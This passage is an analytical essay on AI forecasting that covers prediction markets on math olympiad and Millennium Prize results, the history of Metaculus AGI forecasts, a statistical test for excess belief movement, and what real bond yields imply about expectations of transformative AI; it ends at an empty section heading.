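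Even with better rules, a gold medal is an uneven measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) shows that the 2025 exam was unusually lopsided. Standard difficulty ratings run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for what their compiler calls "brutal" ones. Five of that year's problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50. The models solved the first five and failed the sixth. Two months earlier, Google had reported that one of its models solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, so reliability was the only new thing the models needed to solve the five.

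An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one. If a second hard problem had replaced an easy one, the same models might have solved only four and missed gold. The superforecasters' 2.3% would then have looked reasonable, at least for another year. But both that forecast and the experts' 8.6% were far too low, because by 2025 models were close enough to gold that they needed only ordinary luck with the problems. A contract on a benchmark score would have been less sensitive to the choice of problems than a contract on a medal.

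### A proof and a prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open problems. It has awarded one prize, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and he declined it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a second of the seven, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI.

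In June, Kalshi's real-money contracts on the next Millennium Prize, listed in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, put the chance of an award before 2027 at 3%. That was a good forecast, if anything slightly high, despite the events of the autumn, because the contract pays out on the award rather than the proof.

Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains the procedure. A solution has to appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent outlet. At least two years must then pass, during which mathematicians around the world check the solution and come to accept it. Only after that does the institute have experts examine it and decide on a prize. Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and the award came in 2010. The waiting period fixes the latest date by which somebody would have to publish a solution for each of Kalshi's contracts to pay:

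| Award before | Price, June 2026 | Solution published by |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | end of 2024 |
| 2028 | 13% | end of 2025 |
| 2029 | 33% | end of 2026 |
| 2030 | 38% | end of 2027 |
| 2035 | 58% | end of 2032 |

Even a trader who knew in June that AI would solve two of the problems by November should have sold the contracts for 2027 and 2028, because under the two-year rule each required a proof published by a date that had already passed. News of the proofs was therefore no reason for either price to rise unless traders expected the institute to relax its procedure, and its reaction suggests it will not. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, says the Riemann announcement has "enormous historic significance" but defends the "unhurried" evaluation. The institute explains that its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance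 that comes from understanding. A computer can check correctness, but people need time to understand a proof. On 3 December, Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not seek the prize.

The long-horizon problem explains most of the remaining 3% on the shortest contract, even if no trader believed in a surprise award. Someone certain of No could have paid 97 cents in June and collected $1 at the end of the year. At 4% annual interest, the same money would have earned about 2% in a bank, so the bet offered roughly one extra cent per share.

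Lost interest doesn't explain a 13% price for an award before 2028. A buyer certain of No would have earned about 15% in a year and a half, far more than interest. Either few people with money to invest had read the institute's rules, or they thought the institute might set those rules aside. The price history also suggests that few traders were doing careful research. According to Octagon AI, a company that sells analysis of prediction markets, the contract opened at 20%, rose to 40% in early February 2026, and dropped to 16% on 10 February without any news to explain it. A few large or copied purchases would produce a rise and fall like that. Under the institute's rules, the price should have been close to zero throughout.

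If traders understood the two-year rule, their 38% chance of an award before 2030 implied at least a 38% chance that someone would publish a solution by the end of 2027. The prices of the short contracts make it doubtful that traders reasoned this way.

The rules could also cause disputes over disproofs. Under the Kalshi rules that Solflare lists, only a proof that confirms the original statement counts, and a disproof or counterexample does not unless a market expressly allows it. OpenAI's agents found a case in which the fluid equations break down, which Quanta Magazine described as resolving the problem. If the institute gives a prize for that result, a holder of No could argue that the contract should not pay because the result is a counterexample to the claim that solutions always stay smooth. The clause is even harder to apply to whether P equals NP, a question about the limits of computing,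 because neither answer is obviously the positive one. The Riemann proof avoids this difficulty because it confirms the hypothesis.

Polymarket wrote its own rule for a smaller, real-money contract on 2025, in which Struct counted 228 traders and $50,000 of volume. The contract would have paid if the institute announced an award "or otherwise" announced that one of the problems had been solved. A similar contract for 2026 might have depended on how to read the institute's December statement, in which it celebrates a proof "found and formally verified" but says that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous. A small change in wording would have brought the likely settlement forward by years, or caused a dispute over whether it had done so.

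### Forecasts of the proofs themselves

To judge forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, a reader needs questions that don't wait for a prize. The closest are play-money markets on Manifold and the Metaculus poll. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* (2025) uses a Wikipedia list of open problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Others are Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* and Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

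| Event | Platform and type | Forecast | Needed besides a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | Manifold, play money | 21%, June 2026 | most mathematicians accept it |
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | Manifold, play money | 55%, July 2025 | formal acceptance |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2032 | Manifold, play money | 35%, July 2025 | no prize needed |
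| Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | Manifold, play money | 14% to 25%, before the proof | peer review and a prestigious journal |
| AI, operating independently, solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | Metaculus, poll | 26.5%, June 2026 | publication in a journal |

Most of these forecasts underestimated the technology, and the award rules don't explain the error. The clearest case is the market on 129 conjectures, where traders put the chance of a qualifying proof before 2027 at 18% in October 2025, according to Manifold. They raised it to 29% by April 2026, then lowered it to 21% by June, five months before the Riemann proof. If the market settles as Yes, the June forecast will have a Brier score of 0.62. Traders on the Riemann market gave only a 3% chance to a proof by an AI model working without people.

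These markets were also tiny. The Riemann market had about 20 traders and less than Ṁ400 of volume, so anyone could have moved its prices with a modest bet. The two markets on Millennium problems had inconsistent prices. In July 2025 traders on one gave a 55% chance of an AI solution by the end of 2029, while traders on the other gave 35% for one before 2032, even though that market allowed more time and had more generous rules. Anyone who noticed could have bought Yes at 35% and expected a profit. Nobody bet enough to close the gap, as one would expect when the reward is a play currency and the wait is years.

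A better-informed crowd might not have done much better in June. In August, about three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that an Anthropic model had made a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". A trader who followed the specialist press would have had good reason to keep the odds low.

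Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI began its work on 1 September after hearing rumors that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. The company later realized that the rumors concerned Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had made unpublished progress on the fluid equations. For at least a week, then, a small circle of mathematicians had information that would have justified a large move in any contract on an AI solution. Kalshi's rules barred them from trading the award contract. They could have traded on the unregulated play-money markets, but they had almost nothing to win there.

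These questions are not separate failures, because they all depended on how quickly AI systems would learn to produce original proofs, and forecasters who misjudged that were bound to be wrong on all of them. The same year also brought AI results on an Erdős problem from 1946 and a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. The 55% forecast for 2025 to 2029 favored the correct outcome, and it came from a market with only 46 traders.

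The rules on publication and acceptance will decide when most of these markets settle. On Metaculus, forecasters may also dispute whether a proof guided by a mathematician counts as the work of an independent AI. The Riemann market will not settle until the proof passes peer review. If the wait is as long as Perelman's, a prize for either proof would come in about 2034, within months of Kalshi's last deadline.

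## How forecast dates for AGI have moved

Questions on AGI itself have no outcomes to score, but some have long histories. The way a forecast moves is weak evidence of how people arrived at it. The longest record comes from Metaculus, the forecasting poll, and economists have compared its dates with bond yields. Its AGI forecast moved further away in 2021 and again in 2025, which the usual account of a drop from fifty years to five leaves out. That account also depends on which of two definitions of AGI one uses.

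### What the two questions require

Both Metaculus questions ask when somebody will publicly announce a single AI system that meets four conditions. The "weakly general" question, which opened in January 2020, requires a system that can do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- answer 90% of a hard set of questions about what a pronoun refers to
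- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore every room of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play

The fuller question opened that August, and Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces much of its text. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt. Finally, it must direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

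The model car requirement probably accounts for most of the gap between the two dates, since robots lag behind language models. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours considers the fuller definition both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, though a system could do most remote work without it. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

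A different problem with the weaker definition is that someone has to try to meet it, and few laboratories now have a reason to make their best language model play a 1984 video game. One trader in the play-money Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game, and the requirement for one unified system, as the reason for betting on No.

### The medians since 2020

The table gives the median of the community forecast for each question. Where Metaculus's own figures are available, brackets show the middle half of the forecast.

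| When | Weakly general AI | Fuller definition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet open |
| Late 2020 | 2032 | about 50 years away |
| October 2021 | 2047 | no figure |
| April 2022 | 2033 | no figure |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 Oct 2027 | no figure |
| March 2023 | mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 (Sep 2025 – May 2029) | 1 Jan 2032 (Jul 2027 – Apr 2043) |
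| February 2025 | no figure | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | no figure |
| February 2026 | no figure | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

The 2022 figures for the weaker question come partly from New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a blog post that logged the median as it changed. The July 2023 figure comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The December 2024 and February 2025 figures for the fuller question come from saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

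Most of the fall on the weaker question came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though people often credit ChatGPT with the fall in forecast dates. The median had dropped from 2047 to 2028 by then, and nine days after the release it was October 2027. The fall mainly followed research news, such as Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could both chat and play Atari games. Gato was directly relevant to the question's conditions, so a large move was reasonable.

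In March 2023, readers of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) plotted the whole history of the fuller AGI question. One commenter, gwern, pointed out that the forecast date had moved later through 2021 and then dropped "like a stone". Another fitted a straight line, found that the date was getting about 5.5 years earlier each year, and calculated that it would equal the current date in October 2025. Using only the data since 2022, this would happen on 31 October 2023. Both extrapolations failed. The median was about 2033 in March 2023 and, after moving earlier for a time, was February 2033 in June 2026, despite three years of very rapid progress.

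The median for the weaker question, by contrast, stayed about two years away. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, 22 months away in December 2024, about 22 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away in June 2026. A forecaster who thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month will always put the median the same distance ahead, so the steady gap doesn't show that forecasters failed to learn. If the median had really been two years away throughout, the chance that the question would still be open after those 39 months was about one in three. Forecasters may have been unlucky, or they may have underrated the chance that nobody would run the Atari test.

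### Manifold, Kalshi and the expert panels

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the fuller Metaculus definition word for word, so any difference between the two forecasts can't come from the criteria. In spring 2026 its traders' "expected" year was 2036, about three years after the Metaculus median, but the average of the Metaculus forecast would probably be later than its median too. The Manifold market had 23 traders, so its price adds little to the Metaculus forecast, which drew on 1,900 forecasters.

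Traders on the real-money exchanges bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. Early in 2025, the price for an announcement by the end of that year was 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. OpenAI made no such announcement that year. By April 2026, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 was 15%. Some of that fall reflects the shorter time to the deadline, but its direction matches that of the fuller Metaculus median, which moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026.

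The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. AGI here means a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year that would happen if it did.

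| | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 (a quarter chance by 2039, three-quarters by 2065) |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

These years assume that AGI arrives. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. The 2057 date is more than two decades later than the Metaculus median at the time, even though LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot. One reason is that LEAP sets a far higher bar for office work. Another is that panelists have to forecast their colleagues' opinion, as in Keynes's beauty contest. A panelist who expects skeptical colleagues to remain unconvinced should give a later year than the one in which they expect the technology.

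LEAP had not asked for an AGI date before, so its date has no history. The question it repeated from summer 2025 was how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The comparison covers people who answered both times:

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
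|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. Herding would have produced a more lopsided split. However, superforecasters halved their distance from the experts. They may have learned what the experts already knew, or they may have read the first wave's published results and moved toward them.

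Forecasts depend at least as much on who makes them as on when they are made. In autumn 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave even odds of AGI by 2040 under the fuller definition. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters using that definition at about the same time gave only a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

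### A test for too much movement

Rational forecasters change their minds when the news changes, so a forecast that swings back and forth isn't necessarily the work of a crowd chasing headlines. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test of whether beliefs move too much that doesn't require knowing what the news was or what anyone should have concluded from it.

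"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Such a forecaster changes a probability only after learning something, and on average learning makes the forecaster more certain.

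The probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

When a probability moves from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next probability must average p, because anyone who expected to raise their forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The expression therefore averages zero. It is positive whenever a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so forecasts that keep returning toward 50% fail the test.

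Suppose the probability that AGI arrives before 2030 goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and 0.4:

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Movement is 0.14. Uncertainty should have fallen by the same amount but has risen by 0.08, so the excess is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22.

This doesn't prove the forecaster irrational, because the two quantities are equal only on average and a rational person will often see news that points first one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecast starting at 50% would have total movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. To reach 1.31, a forecast would have to swing between 30% and 70% more than eight times. They advise using the standard version of the test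 only on data with total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 50% produces 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, so applying the test takes at least a dozen resolved questions, and many more if they start near 0% or 100%.

A dozen AGI questions wouldn't be enough to test for irrationality, because the same news moves all of them, much as every contract in the GPT-6 ladder depended on one release date. A test that treated the questions as independent would find irrationality far too often.

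The test also doesn't apply to the median dates in the table, because it requires the probability of a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of changing estimates of a quantity could come from a rational person. Probabilities have a fixed range from 0 to 1, but dates don't, and a large enough chance of a very late arrival can justify a swing of any number of years.

Interpolating linearly between Metaculus's quartiles puts the chance of AGI before 2030, under the fuller definition, at roughly 39% in December 2024, 48% in February 2025, 30% in June 2026 and 42% in the latest listing. Total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is about 0.055. Uncertainty barely changed, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by about 0.06. A forecast that starts at 39% should on average move by 0.24 on this measure before it resolves, so these swings are well within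 what a rational forecaster might do. The four readings miss any movement between them, such as the September 2032 median that Longterm Wiki recorded in March 2026. Still, a three-year jump in a median date can be a modest change in probability.

In Augenblick and Rabin's data, more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events revised their forecasts about 20% too much, and those who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a real-money betting exchange, moved by close to the right amount once the analysis left out very rapid changes. Markets may therefore cancel out some individual overreaction, though sports bets are settled within hours, unlike forecasts about AGI.

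One analysis applied the test to AI questions, using Metaculus data up to March 2023. Across 199 AI questions, average movement in the second half of each question's life was 0.0219 and average uncertainty fell by 0.0144, so forecasts moved about 50% more than they should have. For all 5,335 questions, the excess was about 25%. Neither result was statistically significant, but the analysis averaged the significance levels of individual questions, which would probably miss a real excess because a single question can almost never fail the test. Among 33 resolved AI questions, those with more excess movement also had worse Brier scores, but the analysis checked many such relationships and some would look meaningful by chance. No published test seems to cover the years since.

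Excess movement would not establish herding, because people who overreact to headlines on their own produce the same excess. Copying can also produce a deficit, if forecasters stay close to a displayed median when strong news arrives and the median moves too little. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives reason to expect a deficit on AI benchmarks. Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd blames a habit of forecasting halfway between the old, slower trend and the new one. This cautious learning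 doesn't require copying, but it produces forecasts whose rise was predictable.

### Why forecasts move together

Forecasts on different platforms do not always move together. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact, while the Metaculus date for weakly general AI slipped by 14 months. The questions differ, but if a single mood drove every forecast, LEAP's higher estimates should not have coincided with a later Metaculus date.

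Where forecasts agree, shared news is the simplest explanation. The fuller Metaculus date moved 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model. AI researchers who had probably never looked at Metaculus also responded to ChatGPT. According to 80,000 Hours, surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked published AI researchers when machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people, and the median answer moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047. The Metaculus date had already fallen by then, which is some evidence of pooled knowledge, since forecasters who only followed the headlines would have moved with everyone else.

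The second possibility is that several forecasts come from the same people, or that the group of forecasters changes. In spring 2022, as the median for Metaculus's weaker AGI question fell from 2042 to 2036, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 within a month. If all 70 newcomers had chosen early dates and nobody else had changed their forecast, the new median would have been the date previously at the 38th percentile, so the newcomers alone could have produced much of the fall. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which adds to the effect. The new forecasters might have brought fresh evidence, or they might all have been responding to the same alarming blog post.

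Traders can also copy forecasts from other sites. The description of Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 gives the Metaculus median, which was then 18 October 2025. Taken literally, that median implied better than even odds, yet traders at one point had the price at 29%. They could see the median and disagreed with it, perhaps because the market relied on industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached. Manifold's version of the fuller question is more vulnerable to copying, since its few traders can look up what 1,900 forecasters think of the identical question. Rasooly and Rozzi found that Manifold prices recover faster from a shock when Metaculus has the same question, which also suggests copying.

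Inconsistent forecasts suggest that people aren't copying carefully, or aren't comparing forecasts at all. In March 2023 Metaculus put the median time from weakly general AI to superintelligence at 42.6 months, though its dates for weakly general and general AI were about eight years apart. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post noted that the time to superintelligence should be at least as long as the gap between the two AGI dates. The latest Metaculus listing has the same problem, with 28.1 months to superintelligence and 38 months between the AGI dates. Medians don't subtract exactly, and superintelligence might in principle arrive before a robot can assemble a model Ferrari, which the general AI question requires. But a market would at least let someone profit from pointing out the inconsistency.

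Records of individual forecasts would separate these explanations better than any chart of medians. Following only the people who forecast both before and after an event, as LEAP did, removes the effect of newcomers. Matching accounts across sites would show how many people forecast on more than one. News should move Metaculus and Manifold at about the same time, whereas copying would make one follow the other, even when the first had moved for no reason.

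Because the forecasts define AGI differently, comparing how they move after specific events gives a sharper test. A robot that assembles a complicated kit should bring the fuller Metaculus date forward and barely move the weaker one. A language model that finishes *Montezuma's Revenge* should do the reverse, and a change in how OpenAI may use the term AGI should move Kalshi's price but neither Metaculus date. If every forecast moves by a similar amount after each of these events, people are responding to a general feeling about AI, or to one another. Most of the information in Polymarket's geopolitical prices concerned whether an event would happen rather than when, so analysts should expect small signals and will need many such events.

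## What bond yields and share prices say about AI timelines

Bond investors have far more at stake than the people behind most of the forecasts so far. The US government's debt has a market value of about $32 trillion, and nobody can move its price with a $31 purchase. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that these investors' beliefs about transformative AI should appear in real interest rates. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the information available to investors.)

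### Why a boom or a catastrophe should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time. They would rather spend more now and borrow against their future income, and they will lend only at a high rate. People who expect AI to have killed everyone by then have no reason to save at all. Either belief leaves borrowers competing for fewer savings, which pushes up the real interest rate. A short formula from standard economic theory sums this up:

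real interest rate ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending this year to spending next year when they will be equally well off in both. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. At a risk aversion of 2, a common assumption, someone whose spending will rise by 10% next year values an extra dollar then only 83% as much as one now (1 divided by 1.1 squared). That person will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.21 next year. With growth of 2%, $1.04 is enough. The formula treats growth as continuous and gives a difference in interest rates of 16 percentage points, or 2 times the 8 extra points of growth.

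In the formula, extinction risk adds directly to interest rates. If there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect a debt, lenders want about one percentage point more in annual interest. The chance of a world so rich that money no longer matters would have the same effect, because repayment would be worthless then too.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), an academic version of the argument. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation across countries, they found that longer-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that earlier studies, which found a weak or even negative relationship, used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or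 both. Chow and colleagues' evidence supports the direction of the effect at ordinary growth rates, but gives much less support for its size at 10% growth, which rich countries don't experience.

In early 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were right that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings explosive growth or extinction, was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and rates would eventually jump. They thought investors were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on a rise in rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used low interest rates as evidence against AGI within twenty years.

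### What the level of yields rules out

Real yields have risen since then. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In August the 30-year real yield was about 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026).

If the formula is even roughly right, these yields are far too low for investors to be confident of an AI boom. They are much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of one. The table applies the formula with impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 2, ordinary growth of 2%, and a boom in which growth rises to 10% a year immediately and stays there for the life of the bond.

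| Chance of a boom | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Certain | 21% | 21% |

A 20% chance of a boom adds only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield. Without a boom, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 22 cents today. With a certain boom, it is worth about 0.2 cents, because people will be so rich that an extra dollar will matter little to them. With a 20% chance of a boom, the price is the weighted average of the two, about 18 cents, which gives a yield of 5.7%. Bond prices therefore depend mainly on the scenarios in which people still need the money.

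The formula also predicts a yield of 5% in a world without AI, roughly two points more than investors receive now. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of a boom on the 30-year yield, so we can't infer from the level of yields whether investors think the chance is zero or 20%.

The latest Metaculus median forecast for AGI is November 2030. If investors shared that forecast and expected 10% growth to follow, the formula would add at least two percentage points to the 30-year real yield, leaving less than one point of today's 3% for everything else. Unless the formula is wrong, most of the money in the bond market probably belongs to people who reject the date or don't think AGI would bring such growth.

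### What pushed yields up in 2026

A rise in yields might be more informative than their level, since the formula's fixed errors would cancel out. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase in 10-year yields between late February and late September was in real yields. Some analysts attributed the increase to AI. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that investors might be expecting a productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) reported that stronger growth expectations were the main driver by one measure.

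ING strategists attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Even if they are right, AI accounts for only 0.2 points of each percentage point that yields rose, which at a risk aversion of 2 means that investors expect growth to be only a tenth of a point faster.

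AI can also raise yields even if bond investors don't expect faster growth. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, Robertson reported, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, describe how data center financing adds to the long-term debt that investors must absorb. This borrowing is indirect evidence that the companies are optimistic about AI, but bond buyers could demand higher yields to absorb the debt even if they thought the data centers were a mistake.

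The US government was borrowing far more, with a deficit of about $1.9 trillion. Two episodes offer rough evidence on which kind of borrowing was raising long-term yields, but they conflict and can't settle the question. If AI had been driving up yields, they should have dropped in early November, when AI shares fell and investors began to worry about tighter rules on data centers. They barely moved, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concluded that government deficits were responsible. Three weeks earlier, though, the 10-year yield fell 0.09 points on the day of an "AI scare", even though two inflation reports that day were worse than expected. Such reports normally raise yields, as Yardeni (2026) notes in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*.

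Economist Tom Lawler compared three models that split the 10-year yield into expected short-term rates and the extra return investors want for holding a long bond. In all three, expected short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 rise, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). That is consistent with an AI boom, but equally consistent with investors expecting the central bank to keep rates high for other reasons.

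### Beliefs that may not reach the bond market

If only a few investors expect transformative AI, they may not have enough money to affect yields. With log utility, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed for prediction markets, a price reflects beliefs weighted by wealth. Pension funds, insurers and foreign governments own a large share of government bonds, which they hold for safety or because regulations require it.

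A few convinced investors may not bet heavily enough to push yields to the right level, because the bet is risky. Suppose someone borrows 30-year inflation-linked bonds that make a single payment at the end and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the real yield rises from 3% to 5%, the price falls by about 45% and the seller gains that much. But if a recession first pushes the yield down to 2%, the price rises by about 35%, and the lender may demand cash that the seller doesn't have. The seller also has to wait for other investors to change their minds, and a profit that arrives only after AGI has made everyone rich or killed them is worth little. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

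The extinction part of the argument assumes that people who expect a catastrophe will spend their savings. Readers of the 2023 essay doubted this, because someone who thinks disaster is likely may still save in case they survive. Few people have faced this choice, so there is little evidence either way.

Another objection is that growth may not make an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) distinguishes growth that brings more of the same goods, which people would eventually have enough of, from growth that brings new ones. If AI leads to new medicines or other goods that nobody can buy today, a dollar might buy more satisfaction in 2040 than it does now. People would then have a reason to save for 2040, and real rates might fall.

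Expected deflation could also hide high real rates. The Treasury repays at least the original value of an inflation-linked bond at maturity, so the bond is worth more if investors expect AI to make prices fall. They would then accept a low stated yield even if the true real rate were high. Current prices make this unlikely. The ordinary 10-year yield was 5.07% on the latest reading, 2.16 percentage points above the inflation-linked one, and investors who expected deflation would buy ordinary bonds until that gap narrowed.

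Uncertainty weakens the link further, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution. In a simplified model by Andrews and Farboodi, uncertainty about long-run growth lowers real rates more for longer loans. With a risk aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of two percentage points in expected long-run growth, it lowers the 20-year real rate by 1.6 points, enough to offset the effect of 0.8 points of extra expected growth.

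Economist Caleb Maresca has published models that reach opposite conclusions about how AI affects interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because the wealthy will control most of the AI labor, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero and the extra return that investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Investors who expect AGI on the same date could therefore push rates in either direction, depending on who they expect to benefit, so inferring a date from bond yields requires knowing which model is right.

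### Yields around model releases

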